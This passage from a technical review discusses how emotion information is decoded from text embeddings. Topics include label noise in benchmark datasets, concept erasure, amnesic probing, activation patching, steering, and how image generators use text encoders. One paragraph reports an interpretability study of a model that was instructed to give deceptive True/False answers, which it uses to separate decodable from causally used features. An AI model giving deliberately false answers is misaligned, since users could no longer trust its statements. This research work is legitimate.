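In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured human performance on 16 of MTEB's datasets, including the Emotion tweets. Two people labelled the same 48 tweets independently, without seeing the official labels. They chose the same emotion for 52.1 percent of the tweets (κ = 0.39) and matched the official label 45.8 percent of the time.

The study also tested 13 text encoders on these tweets with MTEB's usual method and gave nine language models the same instructions as the annotators.

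| Who or what chose the emotion | Learned from labelled tweets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | no | 45.8% |
| Nine language models | no | 29.2% to 43.1% |
| Eleven of the encoders | yes | 33.8% to 56.2% |
| Stella, an encoder | yes | 71.9% |
| Jasper, an encoder | yes | 75.4% |

El Assadi and colleagues contrast the human score with a best model score of 87.1 percent, but that number is Jasper's average over four English classification datasets. Their full results put Jasper at 75.4 percent on the Emotion tweets, well above the median encoder's 44.0 percent, which is slightly below the two people's score. With 48 tweets, the 95 percent confidence interval for the human score runs from 32.6 to 59.7 percent, and only Jasper's and Stella's scores fall outside it.

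Two encoders did much better than people, and the other eleven did about as well as people. El Assadi and colleagues argue that the "superhuman" scores come from reproducing arbitrary labelling patterns rather than from a better understanding of emotion, and they recommend replacing the dataset. Some of its labels do look arbitrary. A tweet that begins "i feel very cheated since i am supporting the family" is labelled joy, and another, "i am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", is labelled fear.

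The alternative explanation is that the annotators were poorly prepared. The researchers annotated the data themselves. They were all men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology, and they had no special training for the task. Many MTEB datasets have no detailed public guidelines, so the researchers wrote their own instructions from the papers describing the datasets. An annotator who doesn't know how a dataset's labels separate joy from love can lose points even if they understand every tweet.

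Results elsewhere in the study suggest that its annotators could be unreliable. On English sentiment, where the choice is usually obvious, their κ was only 0.24 and their accuracy 77.5 percent. The nine language models scored between 93 and 100 percent on the same texts with the same instructions, so the sentiment labels must be readable from the text and can't explain the low human agreement.

The Emotion tweets are different because the language models did badly too. No person or model did well on them without seeing labelled examples, which fits the view that the labels depend on conventions that can't be guessed from the tweets. Missing guidelines don't fully explain this, because if the labels came from hashtags, there never were any guidelines, only a list that assigned #strange to surprise. But the language models worked from the same home-made instructions as the people, so poor instructions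 could account for part of the result.

The labels don't seem to be the only problem. On the MTEB tweets, the annotators matched the official label almost as often as they matched each other (45.8 percent compared with 52.1 percent). The gap was far larger in Štajner's test (28.2 percent compared with 50.4 percent). The official MTEB label therefore agrees with the annotators roughly as often as a third annotator would, and much of the difficulty seems to be that short tweets are ambiguous. It would help to show new annotators the same few labelled tweets per emotion that the probe gets and measure how much their accuracy improves.

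### How label errors limit a score

Suppose 70 percent of the labels in a six-emotion dataset are correct and the other 30 percent were drawn at random. A reader who always recognises the true emotion matches all the correct labels and, by luck, one sixth of the random ones:

0.70 + 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.75

This perfect reader gets a score of 75 percent. In general, if a share r of the labels is random, there are K equally likely labels, and a reader's true accuracy is a, the expected measured accuracy is

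(1 − r)a + r/K

With r = 0.3 and K = 6, a probe that is really 90 percent accurate scores 68 percent, and one that is really 80 percent accurate scores 61. The noise lowers both scores and shrinks the difference between them from 10 points to 7. That is too little to explain why linear probes and small neural networks scored almost the same on GoEmotions. Random errors in the test labels would shrink a large gap by a third or so, but they wouldn't make it vanish. (Errors in the training labels could do more, since a flexible model is more likely to fit them.)

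Errors in training labels matter most when there are few labels. In this example, some randomly drawn labels are correct by chance, which leaves a quarter of all labels wrong. If a probe learns from only 16 "fear" texts, as in MTEB-style tests, about 4 of them would express something else.

Agreement figures allow a rough estimate for the MTEB tweets. Assume that each tweet has one true emotion, that the two annotators are equally accurate, and that all errors are independent and spread evenly over the other five emotions. An annotator with accuracy a then agrees with the other one at a rate of

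a² + (1 − a)²/5

Setting this to 0.521 gives an annotator accuracy of about 71 percent. An annotator this accurate would match the official labels 45.8 percent of the time if about 61 percent of those labels were correct. A perfect reader would then score about 61 percent, well below Jasper's 75.4 percent.

This estimate is uncertain. Replacing the human score of 45.8 percent with either end of its confidence interval gives 41 or 83 percent correct labels, so Jasper may not have scored above the ceiling. The estimate also assumes that each tweet has one true emotion, which is doubtful. El Assadi and colleagues quote a tweet that contains both fear and joy, because its writer was anxious all day but had a very good first day at work.

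A probe can score above the ceiling if the label errors aren't random. Suppose 70 percent of the labels are correct, 15 percent are random, and 15 percent are wrong in a regular way, such as annoyed tweets about odd events that are all labeled "surprise". The perfect reader misses every regular error and scores 70 + 2.5 = 72.5 percent. A probe that reads emotion perfectly and has also learned the regular errors scores 70 + 15 + 2.5 = 87.5 percent. The extra 15 points come from predicting the dataset's labeling mistakes, so they don't measure how well the probe decodes emotion.

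Some tweets in the Emotion dataset appear twice with different labels, and no probe could get both right. A table of repeated texts in MTEB's datasets, hosted by Hugging Face, lists 14 Emotion test tweets that also occur in the training or validation data, all with a different label there. The training data contain another 31 repeats, and only one has the same label both times. This doesn't mean that nearly all labels are unreliable, because someone may have already deleted the copies whose labels matched.

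Ratings have a ceiling too. If each rater's score is the word's true value plus independent noise, the highest R² that a probe can expect is

V / (V + N/n)

where V is the variance of the true values, N is the noise variance of a single rater and n is the number of raters. With V = 0.16 and N = 0.32, the ceiling is 0.33 for one rater and 0.80 for the average of eight. Averaging removes much of the noise, which is a reason to trust the word lexicons more than the tweets as a measure of how well a probe works. If the ceiling for NRC-VAD were 0.80, the best linear R² of 0.64 would be four fifths of what is achievable.

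### Encoders that have already trained on the benchmark

An encoder frozen for a probing experiment keeps what it learned in earlier training. Developers can make training pairs from a labelled dataset by treating two tweets with the same emotion label as similar. Training then moves the embeddings of fearful tweets closer together and away from those of joyful ones. If the developers used the training portion of the Emotion tweets, a probe will do well on the test portion, even though the probe wasn't trained on those tweets, because the encoder has in effect been fine-tuned on the task. The encoder may also have learned quirks in how the dataset was labelled along with the emotions.

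Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe this as a problem for the whole benchmark. They find that the highest-ranked encoders on the older English version got there by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked ones might do better on unfamiliar data. To make the overlap visible, the leaderboard gives a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is how many of them the encoder trained on. The maintainers first hid every encoder known to have trained on any of the datasets, but users objected that this punished developers for being open about their data.

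The zero-shot score is the percentage of a benchmark's datasets that an encoder was not trained on, so it is of limited help in checking any one dataset. An encoder that scores 95 percent on a benchmark of 40 datasets was trained on two of them, and the Emotion tweets may or may not be one of the two. The score also depends on what developers disclose about their training data.

El Assadi and colleagues don't report whether Jasper and Stella trained on the Emotion tweets, and they note that information about training data is often unavailable. Training on those tweets would explain why these two encoders scored over 70 percent and the other eleven no more than 56. But the two are related, and their developers trained them by distillation, which means teaching a model to imitate other models. An encoder trained this way could pick up a dataset's labelling patterns from the models it imitates,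 without training on the dataset itself. The repeated tweets can't have raised any encoder's score, because there are only 14 among the 2,000 test tweets and memorising their training labels would produce wrong answers.

The problem may extend to the encoders that Ciani and colleagues probed, most of which came from the top of the MTEB leaderboard. An encoder trained to separate fearful tweets from joyful ones would probably also be better at separating Reddit comments, even if it had never seen GoEmotions. Emotion would still be decodable from its embeddings, but the scores can't establish that the emotion information arises from general training on text, without emotion labels. Establishing that would require encoders with fully documented training data, and test texts that people labelled after the encoders were finished.

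## How can one test whether decoded information is used?

Researchers test whether a downstream model uses the emotion information in a vector by changing that information and measuring the effect on the output. A probing score can't replace this test, because in several experiments, information that a probe decoded accurately had little or no effect on the output. In one of these experiments, a model also relied on information that a linear probe could barely find. A weakness of these tests is that an edit aimed at one concept usually changes others too.

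### Three small examples

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 for a fearful story and −1 for a calm one. The second, x₂, is 1 if the story takes place at night and −1 if it takes place by day. Fear is equally common at both times. The downstream model illustrates the stories and sets the darkness of each picture to x₂. A probe with weights (1, 0) detects fear with 100 percent accuracy, but setting x₁ to zero deletes all the information about fear without changing any of the pictures.

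Now suppose the encoder doesn't record fear at all. The first coordinate shows whether the writing is formal, and the second, x₂, shows whether the story happens at night or by day. If 90 percent of the fearful stories happen at night and 90 percent of the calm ones happen by day, a fear probe puts its weight on x₂ and is 90 percent accurate. Setting x₂ to zero changes every picture because the illustrator uses the time of day, but a researcher might take this as evidence that it uses fear.

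The third case is the earlier "same sign" code (XOR), which no linear probe can detect. The downstream model outputs x₁x₂, which is 1 for fearful stories and −1 for calm ones, so its output depends only on whether the story is fearful. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't rule out that a model uses the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that trained encoders can resemble the first example. They trained encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some encoders saw only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Others saw equally many ordinary pairs. They then probed all the encoders for tense. For one type of encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8 percent when tense was useless and 82.9 percent otherwise.

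Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and tense was again about as decodable in both versions. In a further test, the encoder had to compare the first letters of artificial strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. These experiments show that an encoder can retain information its task doesn't require, but not that the trained classifier ignores that information, because Ravichander and colleagues changed the training data and did not alter the vectors the encoder produced.

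### Erasing a concept direction by direction

Concept erasure edits vectors so that a given kind of probe can no longer recover a concept. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, the researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the part of each vector that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

The sentence about the locked door had the embedding x = (0.6, −0.2, 0.9), and the fear probe had the weights w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5). Since w·x = 1.55 and ‖w‖² = 3.5, the edited embedding is about (−0.06, 0.24, 0.68). Its dot product with w is zero. The same is true of every other edited text, so the probe's output depends only on its bias, and every text gets a fear probability of 0.32.

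A new probe trained on the edited vectors can often find fear along another direction. The researcher removes that direction too, and continues until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on static word vectors, using words strongly associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors was still 85.0 percent accurate. INLP removes the information a linear probe can find, but a nonlinear downstream model may still be able to use what remains.

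### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it. They first checked that a linear probe could decode the property from BERT's hidden states. They then erased it with INLP, passed the edited states to the rest of the model, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. If performance falls, the edit removed something necessary for those predictions.

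Removing hundreds of directions could damage a model regardless of what they encode, so the method needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, property erased | Words correct, random directions removed |
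|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe identified where phrases start much better than chance, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions. The result for grammatical roles is much less informative because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties tested, probing accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, although six is a small sample.

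Their second control checked whether the edit removed more than the property. They attached the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the output layer. For parts of speech, performance recovered fully, so the missing label was enough to explain the drop in performance. For grammatical roles, performance reached only 73.8 percent, so the edit had probably removed other useful information.

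If erasing a property at one layer does not hurt a deep model's performance, that is only weak evidence that the model never uses the property. Elazar and colleagues suggest, for example, that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer. When they erased parts of speech at one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, apparently because those layers had rebuilt the information from traces that INLP had missed.

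### Erasure in a single step

INLP often removes more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with one projection along a well-chosen direction. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the smallest edit that is certain to work. Its central theorem is that no linear probe can beat a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same average vector. "Beat" here refers to any convex loss, such as the losses for logistic regression and least squares. The edit is

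r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average vector. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Every vector moves along the line that connects the averages.

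For the illustrated stories, again let x₁ record fear, and let x₂ record the time of day, with 90 percent of fearful stories set at night and 90 percent of calm ones by day. The class averages are (1, 0.8) for fearful stories and (−1, −0.8) for calm ones, and the formula gives r(x) = (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁).

| Story | Share of stories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful, night | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
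| Fearful, day | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) |
| Calm, night | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| Calm, day | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

Both classes now average (0, 0), so a logistic regression learns nothing from the edited vectors. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their averages are equal. In the table, x₂ alone ranks a fearful story above a calm one 81 percent of the time. If fear follows the same-sign code, the averages are equal from the start, so LEACE changes nothing.

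*LEACE* reports that its method removed 17 dimensions when erasing part-of-speech information from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so a researcher who used only INLP would probably have misidentified the layer where the information matters most.

Because LEACE makes such small edits, it can erase a concept at every layer in turn, which stops later layers from restoring it in linear form. The language model LLaMA 7B had a prediction error of 0.69 bits per byte of text before the edit, and removing random directions did not change it. The error rose to 1.73 after LEACE erased parts of speech at every layer, and to 3.24 after an older method erased them. Both methods hide the concept from linear probes, so the extra damage must come from other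 information that the older method removed. Comparing the erasure methods revealed this problem, which removing random directions alone would not have done.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. To test for fear, a researcher might run a language model on a fearful text and a matching calm one, copy one token's hidden state from the first run into the second, and let the model continue. If the second run's output becomes more like the first's, the copied state affects the output.

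The direction of copying determines what the test shows, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a state from the fearful run into the calm one tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the fearful output, while copying from the calm run into the fearful one tests whether the state it replaces was necessary for that output. In their example, a small circuit detects the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word breaks the circuit, so all of them are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient, but restoring only the head is not, because the information about "Peace" is still missing.

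With a single embedding for the whole text, replacing everything would prove nothing, because the downstream model would simply receive the other text. The patch has to be limited to the suspected emotion direction. If u is that direction with length 1, x is the calm embedding and s is the fearful one, the patched vector is

x′ = x + [(s − x)·u] u

A patch along a random direction, or from another calm text, should have much less effect. The second control checks that the output responds to the emotion rather than to just any change of text.

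### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's vectors, h′ = h + αv, and doesn't require a second text. If adding a fear direction makes the output more fearful, the direction is sufficient to influence the model that way. The controls are to add random directions of the same length and to check outputs that fear should not affect.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, show how useful the random control can be. They tried to change the category a language model assigned to an item, for example by subtracting a "part of France" direction from the hidden states for Paris and adding a "part of Germany" direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new category became more probable than the old one in 56 percent of cases, compared with 0.14 percent for random changes of the same length, so the size of the change alone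 clearly didn't cause the effect.

When an edit removes a direction, a random direction of equal length may not be a strict enough control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so removing it hardly changes the vector. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore also used random directions that removed as much of the vector as the direction they were testing.

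Zhang and colleagues took models trained on both text and images, removed the direction that separates the two, and tested the models on written puzzles. Chameleon-7B's accuracy fell 27.6 points on navigation puzzles but rose 5.6 points on logical expressions, the unrelated task. In the matched test, removing the direction from a block of eight layers reduced accuracy by 15.2 points more on spatial puzzles than on logical ones. Removing matched random directions gave a difference of −1.9 points.

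Adding a fixed amount of the same direction did not reliably restore performance, seemingly because the model needs a different amount at each token. A model may therefore use a direction even when steering along it fails.

Steering can also change a model's output when the model doesn't normally use the decoded information. Suppose x₁ is always 1 or −1 for real text, and a downstream model outputs x₁ − 2 when this is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is zero for every real text, but steering x₁ up to 5 raises it to 3. Showing that a small change to x₁ affects the output, or that removing the direction harms performance, helps rule this out.

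### Where decoding and use come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a model and what affects its output. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. The model processes an image as a grid of patches, along with a CLS token that collects information about the whole image. Huang and Chang copied hidden states between paired images, one with more shapes than the other, and separately trained linear probes to predict the count.

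In the middle layers, copying the state of a shape that appeared in both images could change the model's answer from one to two, or from two to one, even though linear probes recovered the count from such states only poorly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying the same states had no effect. For the CLS token, probes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying its state changed the answer only near the end. The pattern held for 20 image pairs.

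The finding that decodable states can be inert is firmer than the finding that poorly decodable states can affect the answer. By the final layers, the model had probably already moved the count to the CLS token, so the copies in the other tokens no longer mattered. The poor decoding in the middle layers could partly reflect a shortage of data, since Huang and Chang trained on 750 of their 1,000 images and each hidden state has 768 dimensions. In examples with more shapes, though, patching moved the answer towards the right count without always reaching it, which fits their view that the middle-layer states contain only rough information about the total.

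Sakata and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They trained directions on part of a hierarchy, such as places in Europe and the Americas, and tested them on other parts, such as Asia. The table compares the share of test cases in which the directions identified an item's category with the share in which steering changed it.

| Model | Organisms, decoded | Organisms, steered | People, decoded | People, steered |
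|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

For organisms, the directions decode categories slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering with them works less than a quarter as often. Qwen3 14B may still use the categories. Sakata and colleagues included only items that the model had already categorised correctly, so it must have computed the answer in some way. The low steering score shows that these particular directions give little control over that answer. Directions learned in one domain also decoded categories fairly well in another but were much worse at steering there.

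A probe's direction can also combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUC of 0.98. The model had instructions to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They divided the direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, here from a set of 16,384.

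Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features from the hidden states. For the "shared" set, they extended both lists beyond the top 16 and took features that ranked high on both. For the "weighted by activity" set, they considered how strongly each feature is active as well as its alignment with the probe.

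| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the shared features did but changed half as many answers. Information from the probe was still useful, since combining it with the features' activity produced the best set. Removing the entire direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the model does use it, but most answers stayed the same without it. The near-perfect AUC does not show this. The study covers only one layer of one model. Nearly all the changes caused by the shared features went from "True" to "False", so the edit may mainly have made the model less likely to answer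 "True", regardless of the statement.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which decodable information had no specific effect on performance. In one of the two image-processing pathways of the model BAGEL, a probe restricted to a single direction was 73 percent accurate, clearly better than probes restricted to random directions. Removing that direction did not selectively harm performance on spatial puzzles.

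### Objections to the tests

The main objection to erasure is that it also removes features that correlate with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that even in a setting as favourable as possible for learning only the concept, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Erasing such a probe's direction damages those features as well.

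LEACE makes the smallest edit that meets its guarantee, but it doesn't solve this problem. In the example with the stories, it reduces the darkness of a typical fearful picture from 1 to 0.2. The illustrator uses the time of day, not fear, but LEACE has to alter the time-of-day coordinate because it also predicts fear. Elazar and colleagues' control, which restores the correct labels, would not reliably expose the mistake of concluding that the illustrator used fear, because a retrained output layer could correctly predict the time of day from the fear label in 90 percent of cases.

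Erasure can also remove too little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* stresses that the guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, not the groups within it. After the edit, fearful night stories have an x₂ of 0.2 and calm night stories have 1.8, so fear can still be read perfectly among the night stories. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same risk with gender and professions. To reduce it, they trained each round's classifier on people in a single profession.

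Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring both failures. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity is how well it preserves other properties. For selectivity, they compare a probe's predictions of another property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the predictions / largest possible change)

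Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS / (C + S). An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An edit with a completeness of 0.95 and a selectivity of 0.40 has a reliability of 0.56. The two goals tend to conflict because a more powerful edit can be more complete but may also do more collateral damage (*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, 2024).

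Newer methods may reduce this conflict. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method and better reliability than three older methods in all but one set of tests. But these scores come from probes too, so they can't show whether an edit changed the concept or a good proxy for it. The scores also cover only the properties that someone thought to check.

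Another objection is that editing produces vectors the downstream model would never normally receive. None of the four edited vectors in the story example occurs among the originals. A model may respond erratically to such inputs, so the change in its output is weak evidence of how it normally works. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every INLP projection shortens the vectors, so many rounds can shrink them towards zero. Replacing a state with zeros is an extreme case, which *reward-lens* (2026) warns necessarily takes a model outside its usual range. Patching is safer because the copied state comes from a real input, although its combination with the rest of the second run may still be unusual.

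Researchers can check how much an edit disrupts the model overall. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features, the hidden states lost 5.7 percent of their length on average, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and its next-token probabilities changed little. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed fewer answers, even though those features made up more of the length (13.9 percent). If general disruption had caused the changes, the larger removal would have changed more answers.

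Correlated features are harder to deal with, and the most direct remedy is to choose the texts carefully. If fear is equally common in the day and night stories used to compute the edit, the LEACE formula becomes r(x) = (0, x₂). This edit deletes the fear coordinate, leaves the time of day alone and correctly shows that the illustrator doesn't use fear. On the original stories, a fear probe could still be 90 percent accurate after the edit by using the time of day, but this wouldn't mean the edit had failed, because it was supposed to preserve that information. For real emotions, researchers would have to balance subject, writing style and general unpleasantness in the same way, and they can only balance the features they know about.

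## Do image and music generators use the emotion in their text embeddings?

Image and music generators use the emotion in their text embeddings to some extent. Changing an image generator's input embedding can change how pleasant people find the picture, and listeners perceive some of the emotion named in a prompt when they hear the generated music. It is still unclear how much of this depends on the information a linear probe detects. Recent image generators often do well without the sentence context in an embedding, so they may not need an encoder that represents implied emotion.

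### How a text reaches the generator

Image generators are usually diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture is left. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, usually one per token, and the generator takes these as a second input that guides every step. Developers typically train the encoder separately and keep it frozen while they train the generator to use its output.

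Older generators, such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion, use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse summary and then enlarges it. Newer ones are often diffusion transformers, which divide the picture into patches and process them with attention. The early text encoders were versions of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with the language model T5, and FLUX.2 uses the language model Qwen3.

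In a U-Net, the text enters through cross-attention. For each location i in the picture, the generator computes a weighted average of the token vectors e₁, e₂, …, leaving out a scaling constant:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij V e_j

a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · K e_j)

Here q_i describes the current state of the picture at that location, and K and V are matrices that the generator learned in training. These matrices determine which parts of the encoder's learned representation affect the picture. Suppose a probe detects fear along a direction u, but Ku and Vu are both zero. Adding u to every token vector then raises the probe's fear score without changing the picture.

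### Pictures from words without context

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, tested how much sentence context three diffusion transformers need. They replaced each token's vector with the average of that token's vectors from at least ten unrelated sentences. The average still identifies the token but contains no information about the rest of the prompt.

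They built three versions. The simplest averages a token's vector over any sentences that contain the token. The second keeps words together, so "cu" and "be" get their vectors only from sentences that contain "cube". The third also requires the word to be in the same position as in the prompt. This preserves word order, because encoders mark each token's position in its vector. Without that position information, the generator would treat "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" the same.

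Another AI model, Gemma 3, compared each picture with one made from the ordinary embedding and judged which matched the prompt better, or whether there was no clear difference. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it rated the picture from the third version no worse.

| Generator | Photo captions (MS-COCO) | GenEval | DrawBench | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.7 | 47.2 |
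| FLUX.1 | 64.9 | 73.7 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| FLUX.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 54.0 | 41.5 |

Pictures from the ordinary embedding were no worse in 72 to 97 percent of cases on the first three sets, so the missing context does make the pictures worse. Word order matters much more on long, detailed prompts, where the rates fell to between 14 and 19 percent without position information.

"No worse" is a generous standard because Gemma was told to call it a tie when both pictures were poor. GenEval's scoring, which checks for the requested objects, is stricter. FLUX.1 scored 70.4 with ordinary embeddings and 70.7 without context, but FLUX.2 dropped from 82.3 to 71.3. On prompts with two objects, FLUX.2 fell from 92.7 to 58.9. Spingarn and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare pictures for 60 prompts, and neither embedding had a significant advantage in 60 to 63 percent of cases.

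With older generators, the context-free pictures were almost always worse. On DrawBench, they were no worse in only 0.2 percent of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4 percent for SDXL, both of which use U-Nets. These models also have different encoders, so Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on the same pictures of coloured shapes, with the same frozen T5 encoder. The transformer reached 68 percent and the U-Net 26 percent. They conclude that diffusion transformers work out the structure of a sentence themselves, while U-Nets rely on the encoder for it. Another possibility is that U-Nets respond erratically to averaged vectors, which they never received in training.

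The good results for transformers show that these models can often perform well without context, but they don't show that the models don't use context when it is available. A generator might use the encoder's analysis of a sentence when it has one and otherwise analyze the sentence itself. A test with conflicting context would be more informative. For example, one could insert the vectors for "woman" and "table" from a sentence about a funeral into a prompt about a birthday party and check whether the woman looks sad.

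The benchmarks test objects, colours, counts and spatial relations, but not emotion, so any conclusion about emotion is an inference. An emotion named by a word is the easier case. The averaged vector for "terrified" still identifies the word, so a diffusion transformer can probably draw a terrified man without help from context.

The prompt "A boy sits on the stairs holding an empty dog collar" is harder because no word names the emotion. Context-free vectors are enough to draw the boy, the stairs and the collar, and a viewer may find the scene sad whatever the boy's expression. If the boy himself looks sad, either the encoder added sadness to the vectors or the generator derived it from the objects. The results for relations between objects make it plausible that diffusion transformers derive it from the objects. A probe might then detect sadness in the contextual embedding even though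 it contributes little to the picture. For U-Nets, the encoder's contribution is probably larger. People could test this by judging the boy's emotion in pictures generated from contextual and from context-free vectors.

### How these encoders arrange emotions

In *Barycentric Guidance*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) inserted different emotion words into the prompt "a portrait photo of a … face", embedded the resulting prompts, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With CLIP, the first two directions roughly reproduced the valence–arousal plane, though sometimes rotated or mirrored. This held for two CLIP encoders, and for one of them with three other prompts. With T5 and Qwen2.5-VL, opposite emotions often appeared side by side.

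Mannering and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer encoders lack a valence–arousal structure. But principal component analysis, like UMAP, doesn't use emotion ratings, so it can miss a direction that a linear probe would find. Testing T5 properly would require training a probe on many rated words and testing it on others, as Ciani and colleagues did with their twelve encoders.

The result for CLIP also seems to contradict an earlier one. *EmoGen* (Yang, Feng and Huang, 2024) argued that CLIP does not capture emotional relationships well, because a toy, an amusement park and a Christmas tree are far apart in its embedding space although all three evoke amusement. The results probably differ because only the emotion word changed in the portrait prompts, while the objects also changed in *EmoGen*'s comparison and their differences dominated the distances.

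As with the football and cooking texts, a linear probe can work despite large distances. Yang and colleagues' finding is a reason not to classify emotions by distance in CLIP's space, but it doesn't show that the embeddings lack emotion information.

### What happens when the embedding changes

Stable Diffusion responds to emotion categories. When Yang and colleagues used it to generate pictures for eight emotions, a classifier recognised the intended emotion in 70.8 percent of them, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Their system, which learns a mapping from emotions to CLIP's space, reached 76.3 percent. They warn that a classifier can tell the eight groups apart even when the pictures don't match how people experience the emotions. For instance, Stable Diffusion's pictures for awe tended to have dense textures and dim colours.

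The classifier's score doesn't establish that CLIP or the generator has a general concept of amusement, because captions containing "amusing" may just have appeared with pictures of fairgrounds. In a study with 14 participants, 88 percent of the answers attributed the emotion in a picture mainly to its content.

A more direct test changes the embedding and leaves the written prompt alone. Dang, He and colleagues (2025), in *EmotiCrafter*, trained a network that takes the embedding of a neutral prompt and a pair of valence and arousal values, and calculates what to add to the embedding. SDXL then generates a picture from the sum:

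new embedding = neutral embedding + predicted change

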